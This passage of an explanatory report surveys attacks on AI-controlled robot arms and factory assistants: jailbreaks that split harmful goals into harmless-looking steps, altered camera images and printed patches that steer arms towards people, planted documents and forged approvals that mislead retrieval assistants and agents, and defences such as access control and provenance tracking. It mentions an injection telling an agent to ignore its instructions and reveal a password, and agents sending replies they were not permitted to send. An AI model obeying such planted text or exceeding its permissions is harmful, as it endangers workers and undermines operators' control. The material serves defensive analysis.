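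### Harmless steps on a real arm

Attacks through direct requests have been documented on physical robots for longer. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, which automatically rewrites harmful requests until a robot complies. In tests on three robot systems, it often achieved a 100% success rate.

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids harmful wording. The software uses a language model on the attacker's computer to break a harmful goal into movements that each look ordinary. It hides the most revealing movement among unrelated ones and checks that a robot could carry out the whole sequence. The attacker then speaks or types the steps to the robot. This is a direct request rather than an attack through a sensor, but someone could in principle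 print such steps on a label for a camera to read.

The physical test used an xArm 6, a six-jointed cobot arm from UFactory, with GPT-4o as its planner. The researchers chose 20 harmful instructions, five each for injury with a tool, direct injury, damage to property and invasion of privacy. They used a toy in place of a person and water in place of toxic liquid, but their text descriptions presented these to GPT-4o as a real person and real toxic liquid. A safeguard checked the requests and the model's answers for harmful content, and the arm's safe mode limited its speed, acceleration and joint angles.

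Eighteen of the 20 instructions got past the safeguard, and the arm carried out 12. In one case, it closed its gripper on the toy's hair. The researchers had supplied the objects' positions so that vision errors would not decide the outcome, which made the attacks easier to complete. Because the test used stand-ins, it could show whether the system would attempt the harmful action but not how badly it would injure anyone.

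In simulation, disguising the harmful instructions made them much more effective. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the instructions without the disguise, 27.4% got past the safeguard and the robot completed 26.4% of those, or about 7% of the total. With the full method, 93.2% got past and the robot completed 77.6% of those, or about 72% of the total. Three other defences helped little. The best of them, which checks the planned actions against formal safety rules, still let 76.5% through.

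The safe mode failed to prevent the 12 harmful actions because an arm can do harm while staying within its speed and joint-angle limits. The safety controller in the housing cell would also need to restrict the arm's position to keep it from slowly carrying a sharp housing towards the worker's face.

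## Altered camera images that make a robot arm unsafe to people

In some robot arms, a single neural network, called a policy, turns each camera image into the next small movement, with no language model or motion planner in between. An attacker can steer such an arm by slightly changing the images, without planting any words. *ANNIE*, published in September 2025 by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions, measures how often such changes make an arm dangerous, as distinct from making it fail at its job.

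### From camera frame to movement

The researchers attacked two policies, ACT and Baku, in a simulator. The policies controlled a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm, with one camera on the gripper and another viewing the scene from outside. For each frame, the policy outputs four numbers. Three set how far the gripper moves in each direction, and the fourth opens or closes it. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

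A policy learns from recorded demonstrations. Nobody writes a rule linking a pattern of pixels to a movement, so an engineer cannot read through the policy to find which small changes would mislead it. But an attacker who has a copy of the policy can calculate them. Software works out how the output would shift if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, changes all the pixels a little in the useful direction, and repeats this several times. It looks for an alteration δ for which

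**policy(Oₜ + δ, l) ≈ aₜ + Δaₜ**

Oₜ stands for the camera images at time t, l for the task instruction, aₜ for the movement the policy would normally choose, and Δaₜ for the change the attacker wants to make to that movement. A cap on δ keeps the altered images close to the originals.

Choosing how to push the arm off course is harder than producing the push. An attack on a program that labels photographs needs only one wrong label, but a robot task takes many frames, and the useful push changes as the arm and the person move. The researchers trained a second network, the "attack leader", which takes the current images and the type of harm wanted, and outputs a direction and strength for the push in that frame. If the attack moved a knife an extra 3 millimetres towards a worker in each frame, no single movement would look unusual, but after 100 frames the knife would be 30 centimetres closer.

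In a comparison, random push directions made 10% of runs unsafe, a fixed direction towards the person made 30% unsafe, and directions chosen by the attack leader made 50% unsafe. The leader needed about 240 recorded sequences of each task for training and did poorly on tasks it had not been trained on.

An attacker can make the arm unsafe by altering only some of the camera frames. In one scenario with Baku, an adaptive attack that altered about one frame in three made every run unsafe, as did altering every frame. The adaptive attack made most of its changes early, when they set the arm's course.

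### What the attacker has to know and change

In the main tests, the attacker knew everything about the policy, including its internal parameters, and could change images between the camera and the policy. The researchers suggest an attacker could do this by tampering with the camera hardware, the memory that stores the images, or the network link to a remote server that runs the policy. The network link is a realistic target if the robot sends its images over public Wi-Fi, but it is much harder to attack if a short cable connects the camera to a server beside the cell. An intruder who already controls that server could alter the images there, but may not need to.

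When the researchers calculated the image changes on a substitute policy they had trained themselves, instead of a copy of the real one, the attack's success rate against ACT fell from 50% to 10%. Keeping the policy's files secret therefore gives some protection, but less if the plant has adapted a model that anyone can download.

The researchers also used a real UR3, a small Universal Robots arm, with ACT as its policy and cutting an apple as its task. They applied the attack to recorded image sequences and replayed the resulting movements on the arm. In four of ten trials, the arm pointed the knife at a person nearby and moved towards them. The replay shows that a real arm can carry out the movements, but not that an attacker could calculate the image changes fast enough while the robot was working.

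### Three conditions and nine scenarios

The researchers count an attack as successful if the arm breaks a safety condition. Each of the three conditions has its own class of violation:

- **Critical:** the arm's tool comes closer to a person than a set distance while the robot is using something hazardous, such as a knife.
- **Dangerous:** the tool or an object exceeds its speed limit near a person, or the gripper opens at the wrong time. For example, the arm might let go of a cup of hot tea before reaching the person's hand.
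- **Risky:** the arm touches something on a list of forbidden objects. This class assumes that nobody is within reach, so the harm is to equipment or the task.

Three scenarios represent each class. The researchers generated 2,400 sequences of images and movements to train and test the attack, and ran each policy 20 times per scenario. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded when it altered every frame.

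| Class | Scenario | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cut an apple with a knife | 70% | 50% |
| Critical | Open canned food | 80% | 30% |
| Critical | Open a box with scissors | 100% | 100% |
| Dangerous | Place a cup on a plate | 10% | 20% |
| Dangerous | Put a fork near a plate | 100% | 50% |
| Dangerous | Put an apple on a plate | 70% | 60% |
| Risky | Put a sponge in a sink | 80% | 100% |
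| Risky | Pour wine into a cup | 30% | 10% |
| Risky | Take coffee | 50% | 30% |

The introduction to *ANNIE* gives average success rates of 52% for critical, 67% for dangerous and 50% for risky violations, but the individual results average about 72%, 52% and 50%. The overall rate is above half in both sets. However, dangerous violations are the easiest to cause in the first set and critical violations in the second, so neither set is a sound basis for ranking the classes.

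The rates for single scenarios are also rough. With 20 runs, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%. The results don't include the violation rate without an attack, which a plant would need to separate the attack's effect from the policy's ordinary mistakes. The 10% rate for random pushes suggests that such mistakes explain only a small part of the result, at least in that comparison.

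### Unsafe is different from unsuccessful

Many studies of attacks on robot policies count any failed task as a success for the attacker, which can be misleading about safety. In the cup scenario, ACT lost all ability to place the cup on the plate under attack, so the attack would count as completely effective by that measure. But only 20% of the runs were unsafe. In the others, the cup presumably ended up in the wrong place or never left the gripper, which would not scald anyone.

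An attack can also make the arm unsafe while it still completes its task. When Baku had to put an apple on a plate, the attack made 70% of the runs unsafe but reduced task success by only 20%. Unless Baku rarely succeeded without the attack, some of the unsafe runs must still have put the apple in the right place. A plant that monitored only its output would not notice these runs. In the housing cell, the count could stay at 90 an hour while the arm moved too fast past the worker's face.

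### How closely the conditions follow the robot specification

The researchers base their conditions on ISO/TS 15066 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016), the specification that supplied the separation formula for the inspection cells. It applies the protective separation distance to any moving hazardous part of the robot system. The study's distance condition covers only the tool end of the arm, so the arm's elbow swinging into someone's head would not count. The condition also uses a fixed threshold, whereas the required distance changes constantly and engineers generally calculate it separately for each moving part, tool and load, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* explains.

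The researchers derive the critical class from the monitored stop and the dangerous class from speed and separation monitoring, but neither class's condition matches the method it comes from. According to Nelson Shea's *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*, a slide presentation from the automation company Rockwell, the monitored stop forbids any robot movement in the shared workspace while a person is there, whatever the distance or tool. Speed and separation monitoring links speed to distance, whereas the study's dangerous class checks speed alone. An arm moving slowly half a metre from a walking worker would stay within the study's speed limit, although in the earlier example the worker's own movement and the allowances for intrusion and measurement error came to 0.84 metres before counting the robot's speed. A fast arm ten metres from the nearest person could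 break the study's speed limit and still satisfy the specification.

The remaining condition is further from the specification, which exists to protect people. The specification's rules for contact depend on force and pressure, which the study does not measure. The study's treatment of dropped objects is closer to ISO's requirements, because ISO requires a risk assessment to consider sharp edges and the loss of a workpiece.

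The scenarios are mostly household tasks, and ISO/TS 15066 covers only industrial robots, though it states that its principles may be useful elsewhere. A factory that followed the specification would probably not let a cobot handle a knife beside a worker. Nelson Shea gives juggling knives as an example of an unacceptable collaborative application, however weak or "safe" the robot is. The success rates therefore measure violations of the researchers' own definitions, not non-compliance with ISO/TS 15066, although these violations are much closer to injury than task failure is.

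### Would a separate safety function have stopped the arm?

The researchers did not test any defence. They also do not report the settings of the UR3's safety functions in the physical trials, so readers have to infer the effect of such functions from how they work.

Separation monitoring should prevent most critical violations if it detects people with a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, rather than the altered camera images.

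A safety plane, a virtual wall that the arm may not cross, could help where workers stay on one side. According to the UR3 manual on ManualsLib, the robot immediately cuts motor power if the arm crosses a plane or exceeds its tool speed limit. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists the parts that such limits can monitor: the flange that holds the tool, the elbow and up to two further points on the tool. The installer would have to define the knife tip as one of those points. Otherwise, 15 centimetres of blade could stick through the wall while every monitored point remained behind it.

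Whether a dangerous violation would be stopped depends on its cause. A monitored speed limit would stop an arm that moved too fast, if someone had set the limit for work near people. But the far end of a long part can still move faster than the tool when the wrist turns. If the wrist rotates at one radian per second (about 57 degrees per second), a point 30 centimetres beyond the tool can move up to 300 millimetres per second faster than the tool.

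The same limit would not stop a gripper from opening early. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that the arm's safety system does not protect or monitor the end effector (the gripper or other tool). OSHA lists released parts and gripper failures among the causes of injury. A plant could add a separate interlock that keeps the gripper closed except over the fixture, or have the arm carry heavy and hot parts only where nobody can reach.

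Separation monitoring would not detect risky violations, since it reacts to people and nobody is there. Safety planes could keep the arm away from a wall or a neighbouring machine. A force limit would stop the arm only after contact, and a light object might not push back hard enough to trigger the limit.

A filter that looks for jerky movements would be a weak substitute for these functions. Under attack, Baku turned sharply off its path, but ACT moved smoothly and stayed close to its original path. The researchers attribute this difference to how the policies scale their movements, because Baku uses the smallest and largest movements in its training data, which can magnify a small disturbance. The two policies also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, an attacker would prefer smooth movements because such a filter would be less likely to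 detect them.

### Printed patterns and larger models

ACT and Baku have between 10 and 100 million parameters, while newer vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA have billions. Research on these newer models in 2026 has concentrated on patches, which are printed patterns placed in view of the camera. An attacker using a patch does not need access to the image stream, because the robot's own camera captures the pattern. The printed notes that redirected language models also entered through a real camera, but a patch contains no words for a filter to detect.

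In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make natural-looking patches that steer the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. One version of the attack requires access to the model's internals, while the other requires only the actions the model predicts. Keeping the model's files secret would not rule out this attack if the attacker can submit images to the model and see the predicted actions.

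An attacker can also design a patch after observing only part of a task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) presents such an attack, which disrupts how the model connects the instruction to the camera image and makes the arm move less smoothly.

Defences have improved, but researchers have measured how often the arm completes its task, not how often it moves unsafely. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence that compares the camera images with the arm's position readings and intervenes when the two disagree. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, three patch attacks reduced task success to 0–7%. The defence raised it to 58–73% on the shorter tasks and 42–51% on the long ones, and did not lower success when there was no attack.

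A defence is much less effective when it starts late, because the patch has already moved the arm somewhere it should not be. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) tested policies trained to recover from attacks. These policies output movements in short batches. One of them completed 48.7% of long LIBERO tasks when the defence started after one batch, 21.8% when it started after five, and 7.7% without a defence.

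Those numbers are for a robot that keeps working during an attack. When the arm is next to a worker, stopping it as soon as the images and the joint readings disagree would usually be safer, despite some false alarms. The arm might still move several centimetres before the detector reacted, so a plant that relied on this check to protect people would have to add the detector's delay to the reaction time in the separation formula.

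## An assistant that gives workers wrong advice

An attacker who cannot reach a robot arm's cameras or controller may still be able to change what a worker reads about the arm. The worker, meaning no harm, then uses a valid password to make a dangerous change to the arm. Advisory systems allow this attack, although people often consider them safe because a person makes the decision.

### What a SmartPilot user receives

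Shyalika, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe SmartPilot, a manufacturing assistant that runs at an academic facility that assembles toy rockets and on a commercial production line for Vegemite, a yeast spread. They call its three parts agents, but none changes a machine setting, so SmartPilot is an advisory system.

PredictX uses sensor readings and pictures from two cameras to predict when a rocket will lack a part. Its dashboard shows which reading led to the prediction, what the robots were doing at the time and what the reading should have been. ForeSight forecasts the next hour's output. InfoGuide is a chatbot that answers workers' questions, including those about machine settings and troubleshooting. It takes live data from the plant's sensor server and everything else from the manuals for the robots, sensors and conveyors.

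InfoGuide uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. InfoGuide first converts the manuals to text, which removes the pictures and tables. It then selects paragraphs related to words such as "safety", "maintenance" and "caution", and a small language model summarises them. When a worker asks a question, the software finds the best-matching summaries and passes them to a larger model. If nothing matches well enough, InfoGuide gives no answer.

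This last rule reduces invented answers but does not detect false documents, because a passage with the wrong gripping force matches the question as well as one with the right force. Removing the tables may make the problem worse because manuals often list limits in them, so the correct value could be removed while a false sentence remains.

The assistant InfoGuide answered 88.6% of factual questions correctly, so about one answer in nine was wrong even without an attacker. It took 2.3 seconds on average to answer, and ten manufacturing professionals rated it 4.7 out of 5. Shyalika and colleagues report no security test of the assistant.

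*Bridging Industrial Expertise and XR with LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Tomkou, Fatouros and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar assistant for extended reality, in which a headset or other display adds computer images to the worker's view or replaces it. The worker asks a question aloud and hears the answer. The system, still in early trials, records each document's version and can cite its source, which InfoGuide's published description does not mention. However, a worker with both hands in a machine is unlikely to look up the cited page. With the best of the tested methods for splitting the documents, the answers scored 99% for faithfulness, a measure of how much of an answer the retrieved text supports. An assistant that follows its documents this closely will also repeat a false value planted in them.

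### A hypothetical attack on the gripper

In this invented example, the housing cell has an assistant like InfoGuide, and the gripper manual specifies a grip force of 90 newtons for the 1.5-kilogram housing. An attacker with access to the maintenance folder adds a one-page service notice that lowers the force to 40 newtons, supposedly to prevent scratches.

A new technician sees scratches on a housing and asks the assistant what grip force to use. The software retrieves the notice because it covers this problem. The assistant recommends 40 newtons and explains why. The technician enters the value and tests the grip while the arm is stationary.

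The housing stays in place while the arm is still. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, two fingers that each press with 40 newtons can carry 2 × 0.2 × 40 = 16 newtons, and the housing weighs 14.7 newtons. But when the arm accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared, the fingers have to carry 17.7 newtons, and the housing slips out. At the correct setting, they could carry 36 newtons.

A false notice could also change the rule for entering the cell. Suppose the manual's procedure is to shut off the compressed air and wait until the gauge reads zero before reaching into the gripper. If the notice replaces this with a five-second wait, the remaining pressure could close the gripper's fingers on someone's hand.

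| Point in the attack | Possible check | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker adds the notice | Someone compares new documents with the manufacturer's list | Yes, unless the attacker controls the list or the approval |
| The software retrieves the notice | Software compares its value with the manual's | Yes, if the manual's value survived the conversion to text |
| The assistant answers | The answer gives the document, edition and date | Only if the technician looks them up |
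| The technician enters 40 newtons | The gripper's controller enforces a minimum for this part | Yes, if the minimum comes from a separate source |
| The cell restarts | The arm runs at full speed with nobody inside | Yes, for the gripping force |
| A worker reaches into the gripper | The worker reads the pressure gauge | Yes, if the worker still knows to look |

The arm's speed limit would not prevent either injury.

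### How often planted documents change the answer

There appears to be no published test of planting false documents among a factory assistant's sources. The closest work is a master's thesis on building regulations, which resemble maintenance manuals in that a single wrong number can make something unsafe. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) planted false values in a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The attacker could add documents but not alter existing ones. An attack on any of the 150 questions counted as successful if at least two of three answers gave the false value and left out the correct one.

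With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 questions (22%). The correct value was missing from about six answers in ten, so the planted text often spoiled an answer without replacing the correct value with the planted one. Even a single planted passage always reached the language model, but it changed the answer less often than five did.

Fake amendment notices, which resemble the service notice in the housing cell, were more persuasive. The thesis tested three, a small sample, and all 18 answers repeated the false value as the current rule. In one case, the answers gave the correct stair width of 800 millimetres but added that a 2026 amendment had raised it to 900. The automatic scoring counted many such answers as correct because they contained the right number, and a plant that tests its assistant this way could make the same mistake.

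The tone of the answers gave little warning of errors, because planted text reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of firmly worded answers by only 4.3 points. Among answers to which the model gave its top confidence rating, 91% were correct without planted text and 62% with it.

The best defence was a list of approved documents, each with a code that reveals any change to the file. When the attack targeted the system's map of related terms, the list cut the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 2.3%. Checking each answer against its cited evidence cut the rate to 4.6%, but mostly by making the assistant refuse to answer. On questions the attacker had not targeted, this check reduced correct answers from 90% to 15%.

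Even with the approved list, text from unapproved documents reached the model through descriptions the system had written in advance for every document. InfoGuide also prepares summaries in advance, so a plant would need to check each manual before the software processes it.

An approved list also fails if an authorised person changes a number inside an approved document and then approves the new version. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) tested such changes on US tax guidance. Many defences look for documents whose meaning differs from the rest, but changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the measured similarity at 0.9998 out of 1. At two common thresholds, these defences caught none of 174 altered numbers. In another test, software that extracted the numbers and compared them across sources caught all 430 attacks. That software relied on patterns written for tax documents. A gripper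 manual may also be the only source for a value, but a plant could compare that value with the setting on an identical cell.

An attacker does not need to predict the worker's question. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that directs military robots and drones according to 60 written rules. They added one false rule that used words common to many commands, and it reached the language model in 17 of 20 requests. The attacker knew which search model the system used. The researchers did not measure whether the robots would have acted on the rule.

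Other results suggest that real systems may be harder to attack. According to *Confundo* (2026), earlier attacks work mainly on short documents, because real systems split long ones into pieces and may separate the planted text from the words that make it convincing. A one-page notice would avoid much of this splitting, but InfoGuide's summaries might still drop a planted value.

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that is less exposed to planted text. It helps engineers at two gas power plants find which conditions can trigger a shutdown. Conventional software traces the connections in a file exported directly from the control system's engineering tool. The language model explains the result but cannot change the connections shown on the engineer's screen. If a name could refer to several components, the assistant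 asks which one the engineer means.

An early prototype used an AI model to read a 6,979-page printout of the same control logic instead. Only about half of the connections it extracted were right, although individual pages had looked plausible. The final design still depends on the exported file, so anyone who can falsify that file can falsify the answer. The design also suits control logic better than a manufacturer's prose. A plant could get a similar benefit for the gripper by keeping approved settings in a small database and having ordinary software look them up.

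### Whether people notice wrong advice

The clearest measurements of how people respond to wrong advice come from outside factories. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

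People also reject good advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) studied how people use an advisor that sometimes errs in a ship-steering simulation. In an earlier version of the simulation, the advisor was right 87% of the time, close to InfoGuide's accuracy, but participants followed it only 71% of the time. They followed it more often when its advice agreed with a standard navigation rule (89%) than when following it meant breaking the rule (63%). When they ignored the advice, the ships passed each other at less than half the distance they did when participants followed it. A worker who distrusted every recommendation would therefore make mistakes too.

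Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short programs. Some programs contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the participants knew these checks covered only the basics. They fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A technician who reviews AI-written PLC code does much the same job.

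Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This does not prove that more time would have helped, since people who suspect a problem also look for longer. In separate interviews, users reported checking less when they were in a hurry, as technicians usually are when a line has stopped.

Visible failures made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. A worker whose assistant is usually right would therefore have little reason to stay alert.

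General warnings about an assistant's mistakes do little to stop people from following wrong advice as they decide. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns with the help of a simulated AI system. When its advice was wrong, they made errors 32% of the time if the researchers had warned them about mistakes and 35% if not. People without the system made errors on 4% of the same cases. The warning helped more in the second phase, where the error rates were 15% with it and 24% without it.

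Explanations can help if the worker can compare them with the object. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, where workers had about ten seconds to inspect each picture of a circuit board. All the workers saw an AI quality score, and some also saw a coloured overlay that marked the suspicious area. The overlay improved performance by 7.7 percentage points, because workers could look at the marked spot and judge for themselves.

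The assistant's explanation that 40 newtons prevents scratches gives the technician nothing comparable to look at, and it may make the false value more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from showing the advisor's confidence. Explaining beforehand which factors the advisor considered improved results, but mainly because participants followed the advice more often, which would not help against planted advice.

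### Repeated approvals and false alarms

Even a conscientious worker cannot check every recommendation. If an assistant makes 40 in an eight-hour shift and each takes five minutes to verify, checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start to approve them without reading, as a core weakness. Attackers could exploit this by sending a stream of harmless requests before the harmful one. The same document cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often, so approving fewer actions manually does not necessarily mean less supervision.

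*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue mathematically and concludes that asking for approval of everything can be less safe than asking selectively. The result comes from a model, not from observing people, but it is consistent with the number of recommendations a technician has to review in a shift. A plant could handle harmless recommendations through routine procedures and ask the technician to review only changes that could injure someone. Someone would then have to decide which changes are harmless, and might well misclassify a dangerous change to a robot's gripping force.

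False alarms use up attention too. PredictX is 93% accurate. Suppose it is equally accurate on faulty and sound rockets, and one rocket in 100 lacks a part. Among 1,000 rockets, it would correctly flag about nine of the ten faulty ones and wrongly flag about 69 sound ones. About seven in eight alarms would be false. Pharmer and colleagues found that people trusted and followed their advisor less on difficult problems, where it made more mistakes. An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms for several days before the real problem.

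Making the system more reliable can lead people to monitor it less carefully. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on how people monitor automation, reports that both experts and novices become complacent and that this is more likely when a system rarely fails. People notice more failures in an unreliable system, but still fewer than when they do the job by hand.

### When a worker's decision is a real check

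Leaving the decision to a person provides some protection against wrong advice. The arm's settings do not change until somebody acts, which gives the plant time to catch an error, and a competent technician would probably reject a gripping force of 5 newtons. But an attacker can choose a plausible wrong number. The people supervising the coding agent missed most of the hidden defects, and the radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, although nobody had designed those errors to deceive a particular worker.

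Defenders of human approval reply that independent instruments and training can make that approval an effective check again. A gauge on the air line works well for deciding whether to enter the cell, because it shows directly whether the gripper still has pressure and does not depend on the assistant or on an operator display that an intruder might have falsified.

A gauge would confirm that the technician had set the gripping force to the 40 newtons the assistant recommended, but it would not show that the force should be 90. To find that error, the technician needs either a trusted reference or a test of the result, such as running the arm at full speed with a housing in the gripper and nobody in the cell. Even a test like this would miss some errors, such as a slightly low force for pressing in the seals, which might cause leaks only months later.

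The evidence for training is mixed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience also helped the radiologists, yet the most experienced erred in more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong. Experience with AI tools, as opposed to programming skill, made no measurable difference. These results support training people in the work itself more than in using the assistant.

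*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, and separating the person who approves a change from anyone who benefits from it. In the housing cell, someone other than the production manager, who wants more output, would then have to approve any increase in speed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites early evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. A technician could look up the gripping force before asking the assistant. This would remove most of the time the assistant was supposed to save, so it makes sense mainly for settings that could hurt someone.

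These measures also conflict with one reason for buying an assistant. Tomkou and colleagues hope that such systems will let less experienced workers do complicated jobs. Those workers are the least likely to recognise a wrong value, and they may never learn to if the assistant always supplies the answer.

Official advice on industrial AI also relies on human oversight. But a plant should count a worker's approval as a safeguard only if the worker has the time and means to test the recommendation before anyone is within reach of the machine. Otherwise, it is safer to assume the worker will follow the advice and to limit the harm a wrong value can cause.

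## Limits and checks on what an agent may change

To limit the harm from a wrong value, a plant has to decide in advance which settings an AI agent can change, for whom and within what range. The usual starting point is role-based access control, which gives each user a role and each role a list of permitted actions. In *Securing AI Agents*, Ganie (2025) applied this method to MYWAI, an industrial platform for building agents that search manuals, answer questions and predict machine failures.

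### Roles and permissions

MYWAI has three main roles. Admins manage the system and other people's roles, Users build and run agents, and Clients mostly view results. When someone logs in, the platform issues a digital token containing their role, their permissions and an expiry time. Software in the application server compares each request with these permissions before the agent receives it, and logs the decision. This check does not use the language model, so persuasive wording does not affect it.

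Ganie simulated 200 sessions, 50 of which contained an unauthorised request, such as a Client trying to reconfigure an agent. The role check blocked 44 of the 50. Ganie does not explain how the other six got past a check that should depend only on a list. Adding a two-step login, which also asks for a one-time code, raised the number blocked to 49. Together, the two measures lengthened the average response time from 32 to 55 milliseconds.

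Ganie also typed in 30 prompt injections, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions and reveal a database password. Twenty-two succeeded without access control, six with the role check, and one when the two-step login was added. An extra login step cannot change how a language model processes a prompt, so the improvement probably came from blocking the senders. The test is therefore weak evidence that these controls would stop instructions planted in a manual, which reach the model when a legitimate user asks an ordinary question.

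The framework includes a formula for assigning roles, which looks for the assignment that minimises

**Σᵢ Σᵣ xᵢᵣ · (sum of πᵢⱼ over all actions j outside role r) + λ Σᵣ φ(Pᵣ)**

Here xᵢᵣ is 1 if user i has role r and 0 otherwise, πᵢⱼ is the risk if user i gains action j without permission, φ(Pᵣ) is the cost of managing the role's permissions Pᵣ, and λ weights that cost. The management cost doesn't depend on who gets which role, and the risk counts only actions outside the role. As written, the formula therefore favours making everybody an Admin, because a role that permits everything has no actions outside it. A plant would do better to list what each job requires and permit nothing else.

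MYWAI's roles are for people, but an agent needs a narrower role of its own. In the housing cell, the agent could be allowed to read the cycle records and propose a speed for one robot program, with no access to the safety controller. If it instead had the permissions of whoever was logged in, it could use an Admin's rights to carry out an instruction hidden in a data sheet.

### When an authorised agent is deceived

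Permissions determine what an account may do, regardless of why it does it. If a planted notice leads the agent to request a higher speed, the role check approves the request because it comes from an authorized account and names a permitted action. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own legitimate authority for someone else's purpose.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, propose treating the language model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, with the surrounding software deciding which files and tools it can access. They examined four popular agents, including OpenClaw, which run on a user's computer and can install third-party extensions. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same model input. The agents also enforced file access at the same privilege level as input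 processing, so a successful attack on one could defeat the other. An industrial agent may have tighter controls, but a plant should check where its supplier enforces them.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a more pessimistic argument. One of its examples is an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. The right response depends on whether the claim is true, and the agent may have no way to find out. A maintenance note claiming that the safety engineer has approved a higher arm speed would raise the same problem.

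The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the approval is genuine and one in which an attacker has forged it. The agent must therefore act with the same probability p in both, so the forgery succeeds with probability p and the agent blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. An agent that rejects 99% of such forgeries also rejects 99% of the genuine approvals that look like them.

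Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested forged approvals on an email assistant that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had no permission to send replies. The same model acted as the attacker, writing the emails and revising them after each failure, with up to three runs of 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. The assistant eventually sent a reply in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% with unrevised emails. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user. Without further changes, 63.3% of the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4.

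Filters offer little protection against false claims of authority. Two classifiers built to detect prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 at separating emails that made such claims from neutral ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dorzhiev's filter, which looks for suspicious words and patterns, would probably do no better.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its proof supports. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof does not show that such indistinguishable situations always exist, because their existence depends on what the agent can verify. An agent can tell a genuine approval from a forged one by checking a digital signature or looking it up in an approval register. Factories have an advantage here because they can require every speed approval to go through one authenticated system, while an office assistant has to deal with approvals in emails,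 chats and forwarded messages. A plant with such a system loses little by ignoring approvals that arrive any other way.

Software outside the model should enforce that rule. In another of their experiments, agents received an authorised internal request together with an unauthorised request to contact an outsider. Telling the agents that outside messages needed sign-off reduced violations from 34% to zero with GPT-5.4, but only from 65% to 12% with the older GPT-5.2.

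### Controls based on where data came from

Some designs address the same problem by tracking where data came from, regardless of how convincing it is. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. Before the agent takes a consequential action, conventional software checks whether untrusted data could have influenced the decision and, if so, blocks the action or asks a person. A forged approval in an email fails this check however well it is written, but so does a genuine one.

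Once the model has read one untrusted document, every later decision counts as untrusted. FIDES, an earlier design from Microsoft, therefore keeps untrusted text away from the planner, the model that plans the work. The planner receives a placeholder, while an isolated model reads the text and extracts what the task needs. The isolated model can pass restricted answers back to the planner, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. Prudentia, the new design by Kolluri and colleagues, also shows the planner the labels and rules so that it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily.

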